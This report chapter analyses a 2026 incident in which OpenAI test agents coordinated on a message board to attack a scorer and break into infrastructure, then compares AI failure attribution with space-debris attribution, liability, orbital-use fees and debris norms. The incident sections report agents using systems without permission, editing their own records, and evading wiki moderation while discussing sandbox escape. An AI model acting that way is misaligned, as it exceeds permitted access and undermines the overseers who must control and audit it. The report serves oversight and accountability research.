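None of this gives a reproduction number (R). If one agent had started an outbreak that reached 1,200, the other 1,199 would each have caught it from another agent, so the average agent would have passed it on 1,199/1,200 times, or just under once. The average is below one for any finished outbreak with a single source, however fast it grew at first. R has to be estimated from the early stages, which is harder here because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

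The data for a better estimate may exist. Wijk and colleagues matched many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and had an AI model rate how much each message changed what its reader did. A researcher could use those records to trace which agents recruited which others in the first hours. But the records include only agents that found the board, so they would not show how many never did.

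Overload explains only the outage of 4 July, when too much activity brought down one shared service. OpenAI does not report that the work then moved to other services and made them fail. The outage instead slowed the agents for a few days, because OpenAI responded by pausing tests and erasing the agents' messages.

### Assignments, HOLD and VETO

Agents on the board also planned together, which neither fragments nor viruses can do. One agent, which had a large budget and had taken over notes from the board's founder, sent hundreds of assignments to others. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of all assignments. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed on parts of the work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to this agent. Because the sample is small, the share in the whole group could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

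Agents seem to have joined the attack mainly because they shared an aim, not because they were given orders. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

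Agents developed signals to avoid interfering with one another. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO and STOP to block an action, and "owner" to name the one agent responsible for a shared file or system. About 3,800 messages, roughly 6% of those that were not files, were mainly for this kind of coordination.

The signals sometimes worked well. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections, and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation, and the first appears to have obeyed. But both were using systems they had no permission to enter. The rules could restrain a particular action without making the group's overall purpose any safer.

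They were also easy to break, since no agent could enforce them. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

Any agent could post under any name, which also caused trouble. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted as another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

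Communication helped contain some failures. After one agent tried a risky experiment and stopped responding, others warned everyone within about ten minutes not to repeat it. But agents also used the board to persuade others to sacrifice their own chances of success for experiments that might help the group. More communication does not necessarily raise R, because whether an agent passes on a warning or a harmful plan depends on its goals.

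It is unclear how much the attack depended on its organisers. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and by early that day all eleven of the most important organisers had gone. The attack then slowed. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which one. Because organisers and followers disappeared together, we cannot tell whether removing the organisers alone would have slowed the attack.

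### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions covering the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. They did not examine the notes from May, how training had produced the behaviour, the later activity in OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's response. This section relies on OpenAI's report for those matters. The investigators did not check that report or see it before publication.

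The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and depended on the company for data. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 was much more complete. With it, they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them and identified the likely authors of six more. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore the most reliable part of the evidence.

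Conclusions about what the agents were thinking are weaker. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyze them. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they missed data and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators found no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. A flaw in GPT-5.6 Sol could also have affected both the incident and the analysis of it.

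Some agents also altered parts of their own records, although the cases the investigators found looked like small tests.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report before publication. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also acknowledge that their wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting decisions. OpenAI withheld certain figures about the agents it launched. Without the total for each model, an outsider cannot calculate whether agents running on the research model were more likely to join than those running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

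The test conditions also limit what the incident implies about agents in everyday use. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make models more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. But the experiments measured only how often models started such behaviour, not how readily they join in once others have begun.

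### A second message board, on a public wiki

OpenAI's agents had also been using DSEwiki, a public but dormant German website for programmers. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, they started posting links there on 24 May. A human moderator removed the posts on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they detected that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names that would come last. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

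The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective made the episode public on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Five days after the researchers went public, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached twelve more websites. Volunteers kept finding more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

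The episode strengthens the case for a common cause, since agents used a very different shared service for the same purpose. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The agents chose their own names, and one agent could use several, so the number of agents involved remains unknown and is hard to determine from outside.

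## Finding out who caused a failure

Attribution means establishing which object, agent or operator caused a failure, with evidence good enough to act on. The word covers three findings: the cause (the event that made the system fail), the source (the object or agent that produced that event) and the responsible party (whoever has to answer for it).

Investigators often answer one of these questions but not the others. When the communications satellite Intelsat 33e broke up in October 2024, investigators knew which satellite it was and who owned it, but Wikipedia's *List of space debris producing events* still gives the cause as unknown.

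### Tracing fragments in orbit

A radar echo shows where an object is and how fast it is moving, but not who launched it. To find a fragment's source, analysts calculate its orbit backwards in time. Pieces from one break-up started at the same point, so their calculated paths should meet there. This works well for large fragments that radar picks up soon after the event. ESA can sort the close approaches of 2025 by the break-up that produced each fragment, with separate categories for Fengyun-1C, Kosmos 2251 and Iridium 33.

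The method becomes less accurate as time passes after the event. If analysts misjudge a fragment's speed by one millimetre per second, their estimate of its position is off by about 260 metres after a day and 8 km after a month. Drag adds to the error because its effect depends on the fragment's shape and mass, which radar can measure only roughly. Better sensors have therefore added many objects to the catalogue without enabling analysts to identify the events they came from.

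Debris smaller than about 10 cm usually has no known orbit from which to calculate backwards. ESA's statistical model estimates how many such pieces exist but not where each one is. If one hits a satellite, the operator may notice only a sudden spin or a dead subsystem. When these signs point to a collision but nobody has direct evidence of the object, ESA calls the event a "small impactor" break-up. This category accounts for 2.5% of all recorded break-ups and 5.6% of those in the last ten years.

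ESA counted 661 confirmed break-ups from the start of the space age to the end of 2025. It lists the cause as unknown for 27.5% of them, more than 180 events, and attributes as many to propulsion systems. Another 19.5% are "anomalous", meaning that pieces came off an object that stayed mostly whole, for reasons nobody has firmly established. The unknown and anomalous categories make up 47% of all break-ups but 36% of those in the last ten years, so the record is improving.

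### Two collisions with known sources

After Iridium 33 and Kosmos 2251 collided in 2009, there was little doubt about what had happened or which satellites the debris came from, but it was much harder to settle who was at fault. Iridium 33 stopped transmitting just when the catalogue put both satellites in nearly the same place, and trackers then found two clouds of debris.

Kosmos 2251 had stopped working in the 1990s and could not steer. Russia had left it in a busy band of orbits, but no binding international rule required its removal. Iridium 33 could steer, but its operator had no clear reason to move it. A public forecast on the website CelesTrak predicted that the two satellites would miss each other by 584 metres, and it listed many closer passes for the same day. Iridium also received too many warnings to move a satellite for each one. In 2007 an Iridium executive had said that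 the company received about 400 notices a week of objects due to pass within 5 km of its satellites.

Each side could therefore argue that the other should have prevented the collision. Neither government brought a formal claim, and no court or commission ruled on the question.

Even the source of the damage to Yunhai 1-02, a Chinese weather satellite, was unclear for months. The US military reported in March 2021 that the satellite had broken up, but gave no cause. That August, the astronomer Jonathan McDowell noticed a new entry in the American catalogue for a small piece of debris, with a note that it had collided with a satellite. The piece came from a Zenit-2 rocket that had launched a Russian spy satellite in 1996. McDowell calculated that at the time of the break-up, it and Yunhai 1-02 had passed within a kilometre of each other, close enough to have hit given the tracking errors.

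The catalogue contained only one set of orbital data for the piece, from March 2021. McDowell concluded that trackers had probably found it in their data only after the collision. If it had been a little smaller, radar might never have recorded it, and this could have been another break-up with no known cause. The satellite survived and continued to adjust its orbit.

Identifying the rocket did not lead to any payment, and China made no public claim for compensation. The rocket was launched six years before the main space agencies published their first joint debris guidelines, so it would be hard to show that leaving the piece in orbit broke an accepted standard of care.

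### The Liability Convention

The 1972 Liability Convention governs such claims. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay whether or not it was at fault. If the damage happens in space, the state must pay only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault, a term the treaty does not define.

Even "launching state" can be ambiguous, because the term covers a state that launches an object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility. Iridium 33 belonged to an American company but went up on a Russian rocket from Kazakhstan, so Russia was arguably a launching state of both satellites in the 2009 collision.

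Only states can bring claims, so a company has to persuade a government to act for it. If a year of diplomacy doesn't settle the claim, either state can ask for a claims commission. The commission's award is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to be bound by it.

*Confronting Space Debris Through the Regime Evolution Approach* (Hasin, 2021) explains why the threat of a claim has little effect. The claimant needs to identify the debris, prove fault and pay for the case, and the dispute may damage trade, investment or scientific cooperation with the other state. Even if the claimant wins, the other state can decline to pay.

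The best-known claim fell under the easier rule, which does not require proof of fault. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million. The source of the debris was obvious, but the Soviet Union could still dispute how much the treaty covered, because its terms were vague.

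Some legal scholars would relax or drop the fault requirement for damage in space. That could have helped China recover its losses, because the source of the debris was known, but it would not help the owner of a satellite disabled by an untraceable 1 cm fragment. Scholars also disagree about whether a fragment counts as a "space object" under the treaty. Hasin would exclude small, untraceable pieces, arguing that a rule nobody can enforce will not change what states do.

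### The decisive error in a team of agents

AI agents should be easier to investigate than debris fragments, because they work in text that a computer can store. Researchers have tested how well AI models can find what went wrong by reading these records.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and letting later steps adjust, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors meet this test, the earliest one counts. The paper's benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures on research questions. Of these, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled for each question, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

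Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step, an average of 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their initial labels and settled those by discussion. Language models then labelled the logs using three methods: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

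Later methods narrow down the suspect steps before deciding which one caused the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called EMFA. It starts from the visible failure and works back through the steps whose information fed into it, marking where an error entered, was passed on or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then considers up to four candidate steps and judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

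*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, which learns from successful runs what normal steps look like. In a failed run, it picks out the 20% of steps that deviate most from normal and passes them, with the steps directly connected to them, to an existing attribution method. Passing on fewer steps helps because models lose accuracy on long logs full of irrelevant detail.

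| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Whole log at once (GPT-4o) | 60% | 16% | 48% | 5% |
| EMFA | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| DuoTrace with the CORRECT method | 72% | 59% | 72% | 31% |

Over all 184 failures, DuoTrace with CORRECT named the right agent 72% of the time and the right step 50% of the time. Newer general-purpose models without such help come close to EMFA's step accuracy on the assembled teams, but stay well below DuoTrace with CORRECT. In *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45% of the assembled teams' 126 runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated tests. *ASCon* (2026) reports that, on a different dataset, a model trained for the task named the right agent 82% of the time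 and the right step 64% of the time.

### When a single culprit does not exist

Some of the remaining errors come from incomplete records. Who&When shows what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures without that information. They collected 220 failures with complete records and tested the same method with and without the missing material. Complete records raised its accuracy from 54% to 66% in identifying the responsible agent and from 17% to 30% in identifying the step. Rerunning the system from a suspected step, to check whether a change would have helped, raised step accuracy to 33%.

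Those figures assume that the investigator knows the correct answer to the original task. Without it, accuracy with complete records fell to 59% for agents and 26% for steps. In many real failures, nobody has the correct answer.

Which agent is blamed also depends on the definition. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered until that point. Under the rule of Zhang, Yin and colleagues, the decisive error would be the invention, because it came first and correcting it would have saved the run. Both answers are reasonable, so even with a more accurate model, someone would have to specify which rule to apply.

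Other failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that handled customer requests for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. They replayed each failed run to find the step after which the correct result was no longer possible. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%, had such a step. In the rest, the agent gave up or stopped while it could still have succeeded.

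For runs like these, the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 96% of the time on one set of shop runs. Its accuracy fell to near chance on failures with a confirmed decisive step. The share of such failures varies widely and reached 87% in a benchmark of telephone-support tasks. A high score therefore means little unless the benchmark also reports that share.

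The progress on Who&When is still real. Always naming the first step finds 16% of the decisive errors in the assembled teams, far fewer than the best methods find. But a method that names the wrong step about half the time is better suited to showing a developer where to start looking than to assigning blame.

Each of these tests also involves a single team of agents, with one log that lists every action in order. When a failure crosses from one company to another, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, each company holds only part of the record.

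### Identifiers, signatures and logs

To link records across companies, investigators need to know whether two entries refer to the same agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The model's name would not be enough, since thousands of customers may be using the same model at once.

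An internet address is a poor substitute for an agent identifier, because many agents can share one address and a single agent can use several. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could link an agent to the sub-agents it creates, and let a service block the one causing harm without blocking the rest. Access tokens, which services already issue to programs that act for a user, could provide some of these functions. But someone can steal or copy an identifier, and attackers could use one to target a particular agent and its user.

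Digital signatures make an identifier harder to fake. The agent's software holds a secret key and uses it to compute a signature from the contents of each request. The recipient checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed a single character. If the signed request also includes the time and a number used only once, the recipient can recognize and reject a copy sent by an eavesdropper.

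A valid signature on a request proves that someone with the key signed those exact words, but not who that was. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials, and signatures made with stolen keys would have pointed investigators towards the victims. A signature also does not show why the agent made the request. If an instruction planted in a shared document misled the agent, the signature would identify the agent but not the author of the document.

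An activity log can fill that gap if it records what the agent read as well as what it did. To make tampering visible, each entry can include a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, it will no longer match the hash in the next one. The log's owner could still change entries and recalculate all the hashes, so an outside party needs to keep copies of recent hashes. Even then, the log proves only that nobody altered the entries later, not that the software recorded everything or that the entries were true when written.

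The messages and commands recorded in a log are stronger evidence than the explanations agents give there for their actions. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that need not have any connection to how it reached its decision.

None of these tools establishes who should answer for an agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends that companies name in advance a human owner who is genuinely accountable for each agent. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said that identity and logging systems for agents were still at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

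### Deterrence when attribution is weak

Weak attribution matters partly because it reduces the incentive to take care. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of a loss *H* by Δ. It is worth taking if *c* < Δ*H*. But if victims can trace the loss and recover it only with probability *a*, the operator benefits only if

*c* < *a*Δ*H*.

A $40,000 test that reduces the chance of a $10 million failure by one percentage point is well worth the money, because it prevents $100,000 of expected harm. But if victims can recover their losses from only 30% of such failures, the test saves the operator only $30,000 in expected liability, and an operator that considers only its own costs will skip it.

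In principle, a court could make up for this by more than tripling the damages in the cases that victims do trace. But many firms could not pay that much, and higher damages would make mistaken attribution more harmful. If a firm has to pay for other firms' failures no matter how careful it is, those payments give it no extra reason to be careful.

Finding the agent may not be enough for a victim to recover damages either. According to Reed and colleagues, legal responsibility for a human agent or a machine generally depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions the person in charge took. Autonomous agents can act in ways that neither the developer nor the user expected. A victim could then know the source of the harm without it being clear who was at fault, as after the 2009 collision. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible, but give developers and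 others in the supply chain a share of responsibility that reflects their knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

Under strict liability, the source pays whether or not it was at fault. The source must still be known, so this rule would suit agents with reliable identifiers much better than small fragments of debris. Courts have occasionally relaxed even that requirement. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California let a woman sue several makers of a drug although she could not tell which of them had made the pills that harmed her. Each company would pay damages based on its share of the market. A similar rule for orbit could divide losses among satellite owners according to the risk each one creates, but states would first have to agree on how to measure that risk.

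Insurance can compensate a victim even if nobody finds the source. On its own it does little to deter operators from endangering others, because a policy on a satellite reflects the danger to that satellite, not the danger it poses to others. Insurers can demand precautions from their customers, but they have less reason to demand ones that mainly protect strangers. Insurers of AI agents face a further difficulty, because one fault in a shared model could lead thousands of customers to claim on the same day.

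Licensing avoids the problem of tracing harm by setting conditions before harm occurs. A regulator can see that a company has left a dead satellite at 800 km without knowing what it will hit. Before allowing a company's agents to make payments, a regulator could also check whether the company keeps adequate logs. Reed and colleagues argue more generally that supervision after the event becomes ineffective at managing the risks of autonomous AI, and that regulation should become active instead of reactive.

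A licence condition has to address a real cause, so regulators still need investigations, but not necessarily a finding of fault. In ESA's history of break-ups, for example, several second stages of American Delta rockets exploded because they had propellant left in their tanks. In 1981 operators began burning off the remaining propellant at the end of each mission, which dealt with the cause without anyone having to establish blame for the earlier explosions.

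## Incentives in orbit and the record of voluntary debris norms

An operator can follow every debris rule, avoid every predicted collision and still help overcrowd an orbit. The owner of a new satellite keeps all of its revenue, while other owners bear much of the collision risk it adds.

### One satellite too many

Suppose a satellite in some band of altitudes earns its owner $1 million a year after ordinary costs, and losing it would cost $50 million. Every other satellite in the band raises the yearly chance of that loss by two in a million. Each neighbour therefore costs the owner $100 a year on average.

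If 8,000 satellites are already there, a newcomer can expect to lose $800,000 a year to collisions. That still leaves a profit of $200,000, so the launch makes sense for its owner. But the newcomer costs each of the 8,000 others $100 a year, or $800,000 in total. The industry as a whole is $600,000 a year worse off.

With *N* satellites in the band, the total yearly profit in dollars is

*N* × (1,000,000 − 100*N*).

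Launching stays profitable until the band holds 10,000 satellites. At that point, each satellite has a 2% chance of being lost every year, and nobody makes a profit. Total profit is highest at 5,000 satellites, at $2.5 billion a year.

In this example, a collision destroys both satellites, so the newcomer bears half of the damage it adds. In practice its share is smaller, because fragments outlast the owner's mission.

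The number of owners sharing the band also matters. A single owner would stop at 5,000 satellites, since all the damage would fall on its own fleet. If equal competitors each chose the most profitable fleet size given the others' choices, two would stop at a combined total of about 6,700 and ten at about 9,100. The operator of a large constellation therefore has more reason to take care than one of many small operators, although it may still gain by shifting risk onto a rival.

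Safer technology does not remove the problem. If better tracking halved the risk from each neighbour, launching would stay profitable up to 20,000 satellites. At that number, the yearly risk would return to 2% and the total profit to zero.

### A fee for each year in orbit

In the example, a charge of $500,000 per satellite per year would stop launches at 5,000 satellites. The charge equals what one more satellite would cost the other owners at that point. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, and carbon taxes work on the same principle.

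In *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020) estimated what the fee should be in low Earth orbit. They fitted a physical model of satellites, debris and collision risk between 100 and 2,000 km to records starting in 1957. They also fitted an economic model to the industry's revenues and costs from 2005 to 2015, then extended it to 2040 using published growth forecasts.

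They compared two rules for launching. Under open access, a firm launches whenever a satellite's expected lifetime revenue exceeds its cost. Under the best policy for the whole industry, the revenue must also cover the losses the satellite is expected to cause others, now and later. The fee equals those expected losses, so a firm that pays it makes the same choice as someone managing the whole industry.

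The fee starts at about $14,900 per satellite in 2020 and rises by roughly 14% a year, to about $235,000 in 2040. The average satellite made a profit of about $2.1 million in 2015, so the fee would take 0.7% of that at first and 11% by 2040. With the fee, the long-run value of the industry in 2040 would be around $3 trillion instead of $600 billion. When Rao and colleagues varied the model's parameters, the fee multiplied this value by between 4.2 and 6.5 in 95% of the results. Delaying the fee until 2025 would forgo about $300 billion of the industry's value in 2040, and delaying it until 2035 would forgo about $700 billion.

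The study also tested debris removal under generous assumptions, with half of all debris disappearing every year at no cost. Removal recovered at most 9.5% of the value that open access destroys. In the worst case, it increased the loss by about 3%, because cleaner orbits attracted more launches.

Rao and colleagues describe their projections as order-of-magnitude approximations, and some of their assumptions probably make the benefits look too small. Their model rules out runaway debris growth and assumes that every operator obeys the guideline on removing dead satellites. It also assumes that half of the debris leaves orbit in each period, although fragments at 800 km can stay for centuries.

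The data also predate the large constellations. Operators launched 466 satellites in 2017 and more than 4,000 in 2025. An operator with thousands of satellites already bears the damage it does to its own fleet, so its fee for harming others should be lower. The model's fee is the same for every satellite, but Rao and colleagues expect a real fee to vary with factors such as altitude and design.

Collecting the fee would be harder than calculating it. Each country could keep its own revenue, but all of them would have to charge the same rate per unit of collision risk, according to CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado. More than 30 countries own satellites, and any country that charged less could attract operators from the others. Military satellites might go uncharged. In December 2018, 430 of the 1,957 operating satellites had acknowledged military users.

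Rao and colleagues point to two schemes that have overcome similar obstacles, the European Union's carbon market and an agreement among Pacific countries to sell tuna-fishing days at a common minimum price. Both grew out of existing institutions. Adilov, Alexander and Cunningham, in *Climate change policy as a guide for orbital debris policy*, are more sceptical that separate national schemes could combine into a working international one, since each country gains by leaving the cost to others. They suggest negotiating over debris and carbon emissions together, so that countries could trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

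### From agency practice to licence conditions

Governments have relied mainly on voluntary norms, which are rules that actors are expected to follow even though no authority can compel them to. According to *A Montreal Protocol for Space Junk?* in Issues in Science and Technology, NASA specialists developed what became the US government's standard practices in 2001, and international bodies then largely adopted them.

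The most important of these bodies was the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), which the American, European, Japanese and Russian space agencies founded in 1993. It now has 13 members, including the Chinese and Indian agencies. Its 2002 guidelines have four aims:

- Release as little debris as possible during normal operations.
- Prevent explosions, for example by emptying fuel tanks and batteries at the end of a mission, which engineers call passivation.
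- Remove satellites and rocket stages from the busiest regions once they have finished their work.
- Avoid collisions.

In low Earth orbit, the third aim became the 25-year rule, which says that a satellite or rocket stage should leave the region within 25 years of the end of its mission. Satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, have no air to bring them down, so they should instead climb to a graveyard orbit at least 235 km higher, plus a margin for the pressure of sunlight.

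In 2007 the United Nations endorsed seven short, similar guidelines, without the 25-year figure. In 2019 its space committee adopted 21 more on the long-term sustainability of space activities, covering national regulation, safe operation, international cooperation and research. Neither set is legally binding.

The voluntary text became harder to ignore as space agencies wrote it into the requirements for their own missions, standards bodies turned it into technical specifications, and national regulators made it a condition of a licence. Numerical limits helped at every step, because an engineer can calculate whether a design meets a limit but cannot prove that it "minimises" the risk of an explosion. ESA's *SDM compliance evolution* gives the example of a requirement that a spacecraft have at least a 90% probability of successful passivation, or 95% if it operates in low Earth orbit and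 would take more than 25 years to come down naturally.

In the United States, much of the leverage comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio frequencies that commercial satellites need. In 2022 the FCC replaced the recommended 25-year limit on leaving dead satellites in low Earth orbit with a binding five-year limit, because it no longer considered it sustainable to leave them there for decades. The rule also covers foreign operators that want to serve the American market (SpaceWatch.Global, 2022), so one country's licence condition can change how companies elsewhere design their satellites. After a two-year transition, the rule took effect in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), 22 years after the IADC guidelines were issued.

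ESA adopted a five-year limit for its own missions in 2023. It also limited the chance of a collision with anything larger than 1 cm to one in 1,000 between the end of the mission and re-entry. In the same year it launched the Zero Debris Charter, which governments and companies can sign voluntarily. The charter's targets for 2030 include successfully disposing of at least 99% of satellites.

These rules still leave gaps. For instance, the US defence secretary and the head of NASA can waive the American standard practices for critical missions. Silverstein and Panda (2021) add in *Space Is a Great Commons. It's Time to Treat It as Such* that accountability is too decentralised for strong enforcement, and that the major powers disagree on whether space is a commons. The first Trump administration explicitly rejected the view that it is.

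### Pledges not to destroy satellites

In November 2021, Russia destroyed its dead satellite Kosmos 1408 in a missile test. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their docked spacecraft. The following April, the United States became the first country to pledge not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). These missiles generally take off from the Earth's surface and hit a satellite as it passes overhead.

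By October 2022, six more countries had pledged not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests (Arms Control Association, *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban*, 2022). All 27 members of the European Union made the same commitment in 2023 (European Spaceflight, *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems*, 2023). By 2025, 37 countries besides the United States had done so (Secure World Foundation, *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*). More than two dozen companies have also backed the pledges because debris from such tests threatens their profits, according to Payload's *Industry Backs International ASAT Ban*. More than 2,500 of the pieces that radar tracked after China's 2007 test were still in orbit 18 years later.

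The pledge is narrow, since a country that makes it can still own the missiles, test them without hitting anything, or develop weapons that attack from orbit. Only China, India, Russia and the United States have destroyed satellites with such missiles, and of these only the United States has made the pledge. When the UN General Assembly called on all states to make it in December 2022, 155 voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and India abstained.

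It is too early to tell whether the pledges have prevented any tests, because deliberate break-ups were already rare. ESA's figures imply about 58 up to the end of 2025, but only two in the last ten years, the Indian test of 2019 and the Russian test of 2021. At a rate of two per decade, four years without one would happen by chance about 45% of the time.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

American policy has recently moved towards faster licensing. In January 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration withdrew a proposal that would have required commercial launch companies to remove their upper stages from orbit within 25 years. The agency may still propose a new rule after a review, according to PRIA's *FAA Pulls Plug on Rocket Trash Rule*, a summary of the official notice.

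On 22 July 2026 the FCC replaced its satellite licensing rules. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said in an FCC statement that companies needed a framework for operating "at the scale of hundreds of thousands of satellites". Members of both parties on the House Science Committee had asked the agency to postpone the change (Neenan 2026, *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order*).

Under the new rules, a company can obtain a conditional licence before it has a final debris plan, but it still cannot launch until the FCC approves the plan, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains.

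DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026) describes a financial incentive, a $10 million bond for operators that choose to join a yearly round for sharing frequencies. The bond shrinks as the operator launches satellites and reaches zero once 90% of the fleet has been launched. The operator must also launch half of its fleet within six years and all of it within nine, or lose the right to launch the rest.

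Such conditions discourage companies from reserving frequencies that they never use. But because an operator saves money by filling the orbit, they affect crowding in the opposite way from an orbital-use fee. DLA Piper thinks the structure may encourage additional launches and larger constellations. In 2020 the FCC had asked for comments on a different kind of bond, tied to the successful disposal of satellites.

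In June 2025 the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act, which would be binding. Its debris requirements would apply from 2030 to European operators and to foreign ones that serve European customers. A new UN working group on preventing an arms race in space began work in 2025, with a mandate until 2028. The UN text on debris that ESA cites in the September 2026 edition of its report is still the 2019 guidelines.

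### Compliance by type of object

ESA judges compliance by watching orbits. It treats a satellite as finished after a full calendar year without a manoeuvre and then predicts how long the satellite will take to come down. The results for satellites therefore run only to the end of 2024, and they can change when ESA revises a forecast. ESA cannot tell from this method whether an operator emptied the fuel tanks.

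The table shows the share of satellites in low Earth orbit that met each limit. It covers missions that ended in the stated years and leaves out human spaceflight. The last two columns cover satellites retired since 2020 and use the 25-year limit.

| Mass | 25-year limit, since 1990 | 25-year limit, since 2020 | Five-year limit, since 2020 | Original orbit already met the limit | Operator moved it from an orbit that did not |
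|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 96% | 99% | 92% | 99% | 0% |
| 10–100 kg | 62% | 88% | 67% | 87% | 0.4% |
| 100–1,000 kg | 70% | 92% | 88% | 91% | 0.7% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 62% | 57% | 40% | 41% | 6% |

Another 9% of the heaviest satellites made controlled re-entries, in which the operator steers the spacecraft down to a chosen area. Even so, this group did slightly worse after 2020 than over the whole period since 1990. These satellites also have the most mass to turn into fragments.

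Disposal of rocket stages has improved more clearly. ESA (2025) reports that the share making controlled re-entries rose from 10% to over 65% in a decade, and that 2024 was the first year in which controlled re-entries outnumbered uncontrolled ones. In geostationary orbit, between 70% and 90% of satellites retired each year over the last decade reached a proper graveyard orbit, except in 2015 and 2022.

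Adilov and colleagues based their case against voluntary guidelines partly on much lower compliance figures. They cited ESA's finding that fewer than 45% of objects heavier than 10 kg complied, and a NASA estimate of 20 to 30%. Compliance has clearly risen since then, but the rise alone does not show that the guidelines caused it.

### The part played by drag and self-interest

Most satellites that comply with the 25-year rule would do the same without it. Nearly all the smallest ones fly low enough for air drag to remove them in time, and many have no engine to change their orbits.

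One of ESA's headline figures overstates how much difference operators' efforts made. ESA reports that the yearly success rate among satellites in non-compliant orbits rose over the last decade, within a range of 5% to 85%. The detailed breakdown suggests that the higher rates include many satellites whose orbits already complied. Of the satellites weighing 100 to 1,000 kg and retired since 2020, operators lowered 51% from orbits that already complied. Leaving aside a few controlled re-entries, only 8.7% started in an orbit that broke the limit, and operators brought about one in twelve of those into compliance.

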